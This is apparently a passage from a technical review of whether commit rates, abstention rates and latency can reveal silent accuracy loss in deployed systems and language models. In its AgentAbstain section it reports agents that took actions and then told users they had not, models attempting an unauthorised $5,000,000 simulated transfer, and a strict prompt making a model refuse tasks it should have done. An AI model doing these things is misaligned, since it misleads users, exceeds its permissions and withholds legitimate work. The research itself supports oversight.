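Faults that change the scale of the scores also change the rates, whether or not the faults do any harm. If a software change halved every x in the screening model, the system would discriminate as well as before, but its abstention rate would double to 29% and its selective accuracy would rise to 92.3%. If the model crashed and returned zero for everything, the abstention rate would rise to 100%.

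Very severe degradation can break the mechanisms that had kept the metrics steady. When Zeimarani and colleagues added enough noise to lower the AUC to 0.70, so many scores reached the maximum that the blocking policy blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers in 20 days. Another policy raises its alert threshold as the queue grows. At an AUC of 0.87, that threshold reached its upper limit, and 99% of the policy's alerts expired unreviewed. Any operator would notice either event, but losses under the blocking policy had already climbed from 12% to 57% before that failure.

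Operators can learn more from the rates if they calculate in advance what the rates should be. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) does this for detectors of unusual network traffic. Each detector has a statistical model of normal traffic and raises an alert when an event is among the least likely under that model. If the threshold is the least likely 0.1%, then on average no more than one event in 1,000 should set off an alert, whatever the shape of the distribution. An alert rate persistently above that bound shows that the model no longer fits the traffic. The method regulated about 2,500 detectors at once. The check depends on deriving the threshold from the model's own prediction, because a threshold refitted to the latest scores would meet its target rate even if the model no longer fit.

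Chow showed that an ideal system's error rate can be calculated without labels, using only how often the system abstains at each threshold. A decision on a case at the threshold has, by definition, a known chance of being wrong, which is about 35% in the screening model. Raising the threshold just enough for the system to abstain on 100 more borderline applications therefore removes about 35 errors. Adding up the errors removed over all stricter thresholds gives a total error rate of 9.7% of all applications, or 11.3% of those decided.

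Fukunaga and Kessell's *Application of optimum error-reject functions* (1972) turned this relation into a test of whether a model is still valid, using only unlabelled cases. The test compares abstention rates at many thresholds with the rates the model predicts. In the screening system, this can reveal a larger discrepancy than watching a single rate. When noise replaces the signal, the abstention rate at θ = 0.3 differs from its predicted value by 2.3 percentage points, but the rate the system would have at θ = 1 differs by 4.3, at 52.0% instead of 47.7%. With 1,000 applications, the larger gap is nearly three standard deviations, enough to justify an investigation. When files are mixed up, the abstention rate matches the prediction at every threshold, so the test cannot detect the mix-up. Chow's calculation still estimates that 9.7% of all applications are decided wrongly, when the true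 figure is 42.7%.

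## Experiments on when language models act and abstain

Whether a language model answers, calls a tool or declines depends on its training and on the wording and other contents of its prompt. Unlike the threshold model in the previous section, it has no explicit cut-offs that somebody chose. If its choice to commit closely followed its chance of being right, a fall in accuracy would lead to more abstentions. In experiments published in 2026, the choice followed correctness only loosely, and other influences often changed the commit rate much more.

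### Equal commit rates, unequal discrimination

Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT to measure discrimination and criterion on one scale for every model. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, so a model that knows what a humidifier does must still take the state of the room into account. The researchers give the state a whole number v, with the goal at 0, and give the tool a number m for the change it causes. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the situation to its goal:

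evidence score = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so the score is 2 − 0 = 2 and the right answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, with v = 3, the same humidifier scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the right answer is no. Language models annotated the tools, but a fixed rule computed the answers to all 1,880 questions, half of them yes and half no.

Dong and colleagues put these questions to 44 models whose weights anyone can download, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's share of yes answers at each score. The slope of the curve measures discrimination. The criterion is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, so a positive criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

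Twelve models had slopes below 0.30, meaning they could barely tell helpful actions from harmful ones. GLM-4-32B, one of the best at this, had a slope of 0.67. Yet the twelve models' shares of yes answers covered almost the whole possible range. The published scores imply that Qwen3.5-0.8B said yes to about 5% of the questions and Mistral-7B-v0.3 to about 83%. Qwen was right on 50% of the questions and Mistral on 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

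Models can also have the same commit rate but differ in how well they distinguish when to act. By the same calculation, Yi-1.5-6B and GLM-4-32B both answered yes to about 29% of the questions. Yi answered yes to 32% of those where acting was right and 26% of those where it was wrong, while the figures for GLM were 45% and 13%. An operator who replaced GLM with Yi on a similar mix of cases would see about the same commit rate, even though the decisions were much worse.

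Most of the language models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed but hardly at all to how much, whereas in the threshold model weaker evidence leads to more abstentions. Among the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could fix reliably, the median share of yes answers was 43%, 52% and 46% at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and between 13% and 17% at the three negative scores.

FLIPACT covers one kind of simple physical question, and none of the models has more than 70 billion parameters. The slope agreed with d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The criterion did not reliably carry over, so an operator can't measure it on one task and assume it holds for another.

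*AgentAbstain* covers larger models and more realistic work. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that an agent should carry out and a copy with one change, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record, that makes it wrong to carry out. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it completes the first task and declines the second. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

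None of the 17 models reached 60%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tied for first at just over 59%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%.

The table gives d′ and the criterion for several models, and the abstention rate these values imply for an even mix of the two kinds of task. A higher criterion here means a stronger lean toward acting. Models in the rows marked "strict prompt" had an added instruction to check each request and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

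| Model | d′ | Criterion | Implied abstention rate | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.33 | 0.36 | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 37% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 34% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 27% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict prompt | 1.90 | 0.24 | 44% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 50% | 59% |
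| Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 1.77 | −0.65 | 67% | 51% |

The abstention rates of GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by only two points, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ of all 17 models. The strict prompt raised abstention by about 18 points for both Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.7. Gemini 3 Flash had been acting too readily, and its score rose by 23 points. Opus 4.7 had not, so it started refusing tasks it should have done, and its score fell by 8 points. An operator who saw only the 18-point rise in abstention couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

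Individual decisions were also less stable than the totals. Across three runs of every task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5's result changed on 16% of the tasks it should have declined, but its overall score varied by at most 2.5 points.

It is not always obvious what should count as an abstention. In 17.8% of runs on tasks they should have declined, agents neither took a forbidden action nor gave any sign of declining. In another 2.6%, they acted and then told the user that they had not. Of these two groups, a search of replies for refusals would count only the second as abstentions, and a log of actions would count only the first. A log of completed transfers would also miss three models' attempts to send $5,000,000 from a simulated bank account, which failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

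### Changing the commit rate without changing discrimination

Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion on purpose by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark from the first section, steered Mistral-Small-24B called the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

The researchers then made the change permanent by training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. On six other benchmarks, all four became more likely to act. Their ability to rank cases hardly changed. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five benchmarks where the researchers could compute it. Accuracy generally rose where a model had acted too rarely, and fell or stayed about the same where it had already acted too often.

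Ordinary configuration changes can have the same effect. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Switching it on significantly improved discrimination only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In Qwen3.5-27B, the slope barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.53, but the criterion fell from 2.67 to 1.57. The model therefore acted more often without judging any better.

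How a question is worded can matter even more. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B tended to answer no however Dong and colleagues phrased the question. When asked whether using the tool was wise, the models answered yes to 15–20% of the questions. When asked whether it was a mistake or something to avoid, they again mostly answered no, which amounts to approving the action in roughly 75–90% of cases. A developer who reversed a question in a prompt template could therefore raise the commit rate several-fold without changing the model.

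One possible remedy is to tell the model how sure it needs to be before it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this by stating in the prompt that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t. By Chow's rule, a model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

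A one-line formatting instruction changed abstention far more than the rule did. With t at 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Abstention should have risen when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, but it fell by 0.8 points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. For as many as 40% of the questions, one checkpoint's decisions could not have come from applying the rule consistently. For example, it declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one.

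These failures might only mean that small models don't know how likely they are to be right. To check, MoonAI supplied that probability in the prompt and asked the models whether to give the answer or abstain. They scored 0.037 on average, where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so they barely used the threshold even when they had the probability to compare with it.

With t at 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. The OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48–70% of the questions and the Tulu 3 checkpoints on 5–6%, so neither a high nor a low abstention rate indicated good choices. Moon cites an earlier case study in which four larger, leading models did better in that they abstained more as t rose, but all four still scored below constant abstention at 0.75 and 0.9.

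### What the choice to commit depends on

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated what abstention tracks by separating the answer from the decision to stand by it. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no indication that a second stage would follow. It was then given its own answer and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The experiment used two sets of questions for four models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, and four sets for four reasoning models.

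In every combination of model and question set, the model abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. The difference was 3 to 22 percentage points for the first group and 5 to 26 for the reasoning models. A model's choice to commit is therefore some evidence that its answer is correct, but its overall abstention rate is much weaker evidence of its accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the first four models' accuracy ranged from 54% to 65%, while their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%.

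Kumaran then compared how well the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would later commit to that answer. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUC was on average 0.16 higher for the later decision than for correctness. There was no such gap for the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option, which Kumaran read from the model's raw output.

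The gap could also appear if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever that estimate fell below a cut-off, its confidence would predict its own decision better than it predicted the truth. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the confidence ratings everything that the option probabilities could predict. If the explanation were right, the remainder should have predicted neither the decision nor correctness. It still predicted the later decision, with a median AUC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49.

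This step assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the information a model has about whether its answer is correct. The assumption is reasonable for the models that answered directly, for which these probabilities were the best predictor of correctness. It is weaker for the reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text.

For Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran also examined internal activity just after the model had answered and before any mention of abstaining. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUC of 0.94, but a second one predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns. Part of the difference is expected, because the decision is the model's own output while correctness depends on facts outside it. Still,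 if the two patterns are separate, a change could make the answers worse without making the model less ready to commit to them, though Kumaran's experiment did not test this directly.

Models seem better at noticing that a question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produced its first word, the researchers measured the gap between its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. This gap correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

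The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, well above chance. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The researchers traced the margin to a subset of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers pushed toward answering, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

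A small classifier trained on the activity of those components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding when to abstain than the models' own margin. The models therefore contained information about answerability that their choices did not fully use. This doesn't show that they could notice a fall in their own accuracy, because a question with a missing document or a false premise often contains a visible clue, but a question that a model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong may not.

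### Data that increases commitment but adds no information

Operators often give a system more data to improve its decisions. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested what happens when the extra data can't help. The main questions were whether a share's price would be higher ten trading days later, which was close to a coin flip. Each of the twelve leading models could give a forecast, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody can know.

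With the bare question, the models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time. With a full panel of technical indicators, they did so 54.0% of the time. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced real data with false data that looked just as plausible:

| Data shown with the question | Share of questions with a forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5% |
| Real panel | 37.6% |
| Panel with indicators from an earlier date | 38.3% |
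| Entirely fabricated panel | 36.8% |

The models committed about as often on invented figures as on real ones. They had read the panels correctly. When Aggarwal asked questions that the panels answered, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, the models never declined in 864 attempts and were almost always right. They could also recognise unpredictable questions when they had to classify each question before acting. They called 90% of these unknowable, and then gave a forecast on only 0.4% of those.

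Whether a forecast was a mistake depends on the probability it gave. A model that puts the chance of a rise at 52% has committed under Aggarwal's definition, but its answer is sensible. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the figure for the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so most of the added commitments expressed little confidence in either direction. A commit rate counts all forecasts alike, and an operator who had just added a data feed might mistake the drop in abstentions for an improvement.

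The models also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Four of the twelve never gave a forecast when shown a panel, and three gave one regardless of what they were shown. Three others responded strongly to the panel, and two responded weakly.

Aggarwal then trained a small model to decline such questions, using 540 invented examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Its commit rate on the original questions fell to zero, and the training carried over to three new subjects. But the effect held only when the response format let the model reason before deciding. Under a more rigid format, one version of the model gave a forecast on all 48 unknowable questions. Developers often impose rigid formats so that other software can read the output, and switching to one could remove a safeguard that earlier tests had confirmed.

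### Guessing rates and commit rates

Evaluators sometimes report how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Such a guessing rate differs from a commit rate because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

commit rate = (right answers + wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and abstains on the other 200. Its commit rate is 80% and its guessing rate is 50%. Another model gets 700 right and 100 wrong, and also abstains on 200. Its commit rate is still 80%, but its guessing rate is 33%. Unlike the commit rate, the guessing rate requires labels.

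The two rates are still connected, and the connection helps to predict when an abstention alarm would work. If k is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and g is its guessing rate, then

abstention rate = (1 − g)(1 − k)

If the first model's right answers fell from 600 to 400 while its guessing rate stayed at 50%, its abstention rate would rise from 20% to 30%, which most operators would notice. For a model with a guessing rate of 90%, the same loss would raise the abstention rate only from 4% to 6%. If a model always guesses, its abstention rate would not change.

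The assumption that g stays constant is a strong one. In the experiments above, one line of formatting raised the abstention rate by about 70 percentage points, and a panel of invented figures raised the commit rate by about 12 points. A guessing rate measured under a benchmark's prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's guessing rate in a deployed system, where the prompt, data and output format differ.

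### No experiment follows one system as it degrades

Most of these results compare different models, or one model under different prompts. They show that commit rate and discrimination can vary independently, but not how often the commit rate holds steady when a single deployed system gets worse, which is what an operator needs to know.

*AgentAbstain* compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the earlier model it replaced, as in a software upgrade. The newer model abstained less, but its d′ was almost the same. Its criterion changed without a loss of discrimination, which is the opposite of silent degradation. Dong and colleagues reduced discrimination by training four models on questions with shuffled answers. The models' slopes fell by 0.19 to 0.61 and their accuracy by 4 to 7 points. But the response curves became too flat to estimate a criterion in every training run, so the experiment can't show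 whether the models' readiness to act stayed the same.

Aggarwal's fabricated panels are the closest match to a broken data feed. False data replaced real data while the models, the question and the available actions stayed the same, and the commit rate changed by less than one percentage point. But the real data had not helped the models discriminate on those questions either, so the false data could not make their discrimination worse.

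The missing experiment would use questions on which the data does help. A researcher would corrupt that data in steps and record the commit rate, abstention rate and accuracy at each one. The experiment would also need current models, because the newest proprietary ones in *AgentAbstain*, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, date from the spring of 2026, and their developers have since released models that may abstain quite differently.

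## Whether decisions take longer when discrimination is lost

People take longer over close choices, so a system with weaker evidence might also take longer to decide. If every loss of discrimination slowed a system down, an alarm on latency would catch it. The threshold model of the screening system can't be used to test this, because it receives all the evidence about an application at once. Psychologists use another model, in which evidence arrives over time, to predict accuracy and decision time together.

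### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two answers. A running total of evidence starts at zero and changes continuously. A steady drift v pushes the total toward the correct answer, while random noise adds a variance of s² per unit of time. The decider gives the correct answer if the total first reaches the upper bound at +a, or the wrong answer if it first reaches the lower bound at −a. Clearer evidence means a larger v, and a more cautious decider has a larger a.

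Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the error rate and the mean decision time. For a total that starts midway between the bounds, they amount to:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. As v approaches zero, the mean time therefore approaches (a/v) · (va/s²) = a²/s².

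When v, a and s all equal 1, the decider is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Without drift, noise alone determines which bound the total reaches, so accuracy is 50%. Every run still ends in a decision, but the average run takes 1.00 units, 31% longer. An operator would almost certainly notice the difference over 1,000 decisions.

The slowdown disappears if the noise or the bound changes at the same time:

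| Change | v | s² | a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Drift halved | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Drift lost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Drift lost, more noise | 0 | 1.31 | 1 | 50% | 0.76 |
| Drift lost, lower bound | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 50% | 0.76 |
| Noise doubled, drift intact | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.46 |

Decisions get faster with extra noise, because larger random steps reach a bound sooner, and with a lower bound, because the total has less distance to cover. A fault that removes the signal may replace it with noise, and an engineer who sees latency rise after the signal is lost may lower the bound to bring latency back to its target.

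Other timing data would not help much. By the formulas of Srivastava and colleagues, the standard deviation of decision times is 0.58 in the first row and 0.62 in the two rows where the mean has returned to 0.76 without any drift. An operator would need several thousand decisions to detect that difference. Suppose the system also abstains whenever a run has not reached a bound by time 2. It would abstain on 4.4% of cases when working normally and on 10.8% after losing its drift, but on only 5.0% if extra noise or a lowered bound had masked the loss. Commit rate, abstention rate and latency would then all stay close to normal, although accuracy had fallen to 50%.

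If applicants' files were mixed up, decision times would not show the loss at all. Each file would still move the total toward a bound as strongly as before, so the whole distribution of decision times would stay the same.

Even when nothing masks the slowdown, its size varies. A decider with drift v = 2 is right 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time, so losing its drift doubles its decision time. One with v = 0.5 is right 73% of the time and slows by only 8%. Measured times also include steps other than deciding, which models of human responses, such as the one in *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance*, represent as a fixed residual time. If the residual were 3 units, a loss of drift that lengthened the decision time from 0.76 to 1.00 would lengthen the total from 3.76 to 4.00, or by 6%.

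### People and mice that get worse without slowing down

In many experiments, harder choices take longer. When people judge whether a display holds more or fewer than 50 dots, they are slower and less accurate with 45 or 55 dots than with 31 or 70, according to *The Gated Cascade Diffusion Model*.

In other experiments, discrimination fell but decisions took no longer. Kvam (2024), in *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions*, reanalysed data from 34 people who watched a rapidly changing line and chose which of two marked orientations it matched better. People chose correctly 74% of the time when the options were 30 degrees apart and 66% of the time when they were 15 degrees apart. Mean response time was 1.52 seconds in both conditions, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect on speed by 25 to 1. If people had no bias toward either option, these accuracies correspond to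 a d′ of about 1.3 and 0.8, so discrimination fell by about a third.

The diffusion model fitted this result poorly because it tends to tie accuracy to speed. Kvam found that an accumulator model described 31 of the 34 people better. This model keeps a separate total of the support for each option and decides as soon as one total reaches its bound, so extra support for the wrong option can cause more errors without delaying the decision. Accuracy can therefore fall while decision speed stays the same, without any offsetting change in noise or caution.

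Mice can even respond faster as their accuracy falls. In *Paradoxical relationship between speed and accuracy in olfactory figure-background segregation*, Lebovich, Yunerman and colleagues (2021) trained six mice to lick to the right if a mixture of smells contained a target odour and to the left if it didn't. With more background odours, the mice made more mistakes and responded faster. They had little reason to hurry, because the wait before the next trial did not depend on how quickly they responded.

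Lebovich and colleagues considered whether the background odours imitated the target, suppressed its signal or added noise. If the odours imitated the target, the mice should have reported it more often whether or not it was there. If they suppressed its signal, the mice should have reported it less often in both cases. The mice instead missed more targets and raised more false alarms, as would be expected from added noise. The researchers then fitted the diffusion model to an average of about 16,800 trials per mouse and found both weaker drift and more noise. Weaker drift alone would have slowed the mice, so in this model the noise must explain their speed. This argument depends on the diffusion model fairly describing how mice decide, and Kvam's result is a reason for caution about that.

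In both studies the task got harder, but an operator worries that the decider has got worse. *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington's disease gene carriers* (Hewitt, White and colleagues, 2022) compared 29 healthy people with 29 carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, ten of whom had early symptoms. Participants judged which of two circles held more dots, and the program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. The carriers needed easier tasks, with an average difference of 7.1 dots for those with symptoms and 5.7 for those without, compared with 4.7 for healthy people.

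Mean response times did not differ significantly between the groups. In a fitted diffusion model, the carriers' drift increased less as the evidence got stronger, and their bounds were lower. The first change lengthens decisions and the second shortens them, as in the table above. The group with symptoms had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in speed, and the trend was toward faster responses.

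Sleep-loss studies can compare the same people before and after. In *Non-Linear Effects of Acute Sleep Deprivation on Spatial Working Memory*, accuracy on a memory task fell between 12 and 24 hours without sleep, while reaction time showed no significant change over 36 hours. The experiment was small, so it can't rule out some slowing. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* reports that sleep loss lowered the drift on the more demanding of its tasks. After a three-hour recovery night, the drift was still low and the bound had also dropped.

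### Hardware, time limits and fallback paths

Many deployed systems do not accumulate evidence until they have enough. A conventional fraud model does the same arithmetic for every transaction, however obvious the answer, so its latency would stay the same if its predictions became random. Language models take longer when they write more. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), and that switching on reasoning can lengthen it more than tenfold. Roughly:

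latency = tokens written × time per token + time for everything else

Of the factors that determine latency, the number of tokens is most directly related to how hard a decision is. The time per token depends on the hardware, model size and load from other users. The remaining time goes to queues, networks and database lookups.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders*, measured speed and quality separately. They trained a small model to imitate a scripted player in a shooting game that runs at 35 steps a second and does not wait for slow decisions. They then compared the model with two versions of the script, one that acted at once and one that waited for the model's server before each decision. The performance gap between the two scripts is the loss from delay. Because the delayed script and the model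 wait about equally long, the gap between them is the loss from worse decisions.

The script hit with 94.3% of its shots when it acted at once and 87.9% when it had to wait, while the model hit with 81.6%. Delay and worse decisions therefore each lowered the hit rate by about six percentage points. On a second computer, delay no longer lowered the hit rate, but worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points. The model's median decision time per game ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 milliseconds on the first computer and from 1.8 to 2.3 on the second. An operator who moved the model to the second computer would see lower and steadier latency, although the gap between the model's decisions and the script's would be nearly as large as before.

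Decision quality also differed when delays were the same. When Shin and colleagues gave every player the same schedule of delays, the model was 5.8 points worse than the script. Retraining it on situations from its own games roughly halved that gap, with the delays unchanged.

Latency matters much more when decisions have a deadline. In a simulated inspection line, each part reached a gate 400 milliseconds after the camera captured it and passed by default if no decision had arrived. With no added delay, the model responded well within the limit and let 11.2% of defective parts through. With 400 milliseconds of added delay, every decision came too late and every defective part passed, even when an error-free script made the decisions. A latency alarm would detect the late decisions but not the model's errors when it responded on time. The percentages come from a very small model in a game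 and a simulator, so they may differ widely elsewhere.

Time limits cap latency, which can make it even less informative, as in Pandey's pipeline that switched to a simpler model under load. In another of Pandey's cases, a service that supplied user profiles began to time out occasionally. The pipeline filled the gaps with cached or default values, and the eligibility rules treated the profiles as complete. Wrong approvals rose slightly for one group of requests, while the logs showed no failures. Deliberately reducing latency can have similar effects, as in a 2026 change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A later section describes that change.

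Pandey proposes recording every lookup as complete, partial or failed, and watching the share of partial ones. This share can be measured without labels and rises as soon as a fallback starts, even if latency stays on target. Pandey tested the method only on synthetic data, so its value in practice is uncertain. It also detects only the fallbacks that someone thought to record.

### Whether reasoning models write more when they are wrong

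For models that reason in writing, a rise in the number of tokens could still be a sign of worse decisions. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 translated logic into a form that a computer can check. Its median failed attempt contained four to six times as much reasoning as its median successful one. *Medmarks* (2026) found that models of various sizes and providers typically wrote more on medical questions they got wrong.

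Longer answers are wrong more often partly because hard questions lead to both long answers and errors. But *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem and found that longer answers were right less often even for the same problem. It suggests that a poor start leads to a long attempt at recovery, which usually fails.

The strength of the link between answer length and accuracy depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best groups, where answers were fairly short, and 44.4% right in the group with the longest answers. QwQ-32B's accuracy varied by only about 27 percentage points across the groups, and its longest answers were not its least accurate.

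On very hard problems, reasoning can get shorter as difficulty increases. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that the average length of Opus 4.6's failed attempts fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 as the problems got harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported a similar pattern in older models, whose reasoning grew with the complexity of a puzzle and then shrank.

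Answers can also get longer just because the questions are harder. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on trivial puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, and average length across the tested models rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000, although the models stayed the same. An operator who saw such a rise would be right to suspect more errors, but would find that the model had not changed.

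Experiments on quantization come closer to what an operator needs, because they make the model itself worse and keep the questions the same. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems before and after several kinds of quantization:

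| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ method | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 4-bit throughout, FlatQuant method | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ method | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

In the last version, the model had reached the right answer and then dropped it in 52% of its errors. Across 28 combinations of model and method, larger losses of accuracy generally went with longer reasoning. This is the best evidence for a latency alarm, since the same model became noticeably slower on the same questions as it got worse.

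Smaller losses would be easier to miss. With the GPTQ method, accuracy fell by 14 points and reasoning became 32% longer. Operators often quantize models to make them faster, and if the quantized model also took 24% less time per token, its total latency would stay about the same. Lotfi and colleagues also found that a model with 14 billion parameters lost 4 points on average under the AWQ method, while its reasoning lengthened much less.

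Quantization can shorten answers too. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reduced the precision of three models' internal memory. With simple rounding, two of them wrote longer responses, but with one form of it, the third, Kimi-Linear, wrote shorter ones and lost accuracy. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes a Kimi model quantized to 4 bits that got almost no competition problems right. Its answers averaged 63,400 tokens against a limit of 65,536, so further damage could hardly have made them longer.

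All of this damage was to the model itself. A broken data feed leaves the model intact, and the model might process plausible false figures as quickly as true ones.

### Comparing hard cases with easy ones

Average latency hides the difference in latency between easy and hard cases. Suppose that half of the cases in the diffusion model are easy, with v = 2, and half are hard, with v = 0.5. Easy cases take 0.48, hard ones take 0.92, and the average is 0.70. If the drift disappears and the bound drops to 0.84, the average is still 0.70, but easy and hard cases now take equally long. If a change in noise or in the bound affects both kinds of case alike, it can restore the average but not the difference.

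Working language models show such a difference. *GIM* (2026) found that token counts grew roughly exponentially with question difficulty in nearly every model it tested. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning task, in which the length of models' reasoning had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.89 with people's response times.

An operator using this comparison needs to allow for case length. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave seven models letters one at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Reasoning length rose steeply with the number of letters but depended only weakly on how close the two counts were. A long, simple application might therefore take longer than a short, borderline one. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026)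 statistically removed the effect of item length before comparing models with people, and an operator could do the same.

The difference in time spent on hard and easy cases can also shrink in a system that is working as well as before. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models had to answer several questions within a shared token budget. The correlation between a question's difficulty and the tokens spent on it was 0.33 with five questions and 0.11 with twenty, when the budget was tighter. In Kvam's experiment, people took equally long over both kinds of choice from the start. The lack of a difference is therefore informative only if the same system previously showed one under the same limits.

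Some failures don't remove the difference in decision time between hard and easy cases. If a software update reversed the sign of the evidence, the system would still be slower on hard cases while getting most of its decisions wrong. If applicants' files are mixed up, the result depends on how the operator rates difficulty. When the ratings come from the files the system received, hard files still take longer and the operator sees no sign of a problem. When they come from each applicant's true record, the difference disappears, because the system's speed no longer depends on that record. Rating difficulty from true records takes more work, unless the operator builds test cases of graded difficulty. In that case the operator also knows the correct answers and can measure accuracy directly.

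## Whether unlabelled outputs can reveal a fall in accuracy

Commit rate, abstention rate and latency can each look normal while a system becomes less accurate. For some failures, no combination of these measures can reveal the decline, even with confidence scores added.

### Two worlds with the same logs

If the eligibility rules changed overnight, the screening system's accuracy could fall from 90% to 50%. Given the same mix of applications, it could still make the same decisions, abstain on the same cases, report the same confidence and take the same time as it would have under the old rules.

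An alarm that depends only on the logs goes off equally often in both worlds, because the logs have the same distribution in both. If the operator sets it to go off in 5% of good months, it will also go off in 5% of bad months. Adding metrics, collecting logs for longer or training a neural network on them makes no difference, because the alarm still depends only on the logs.

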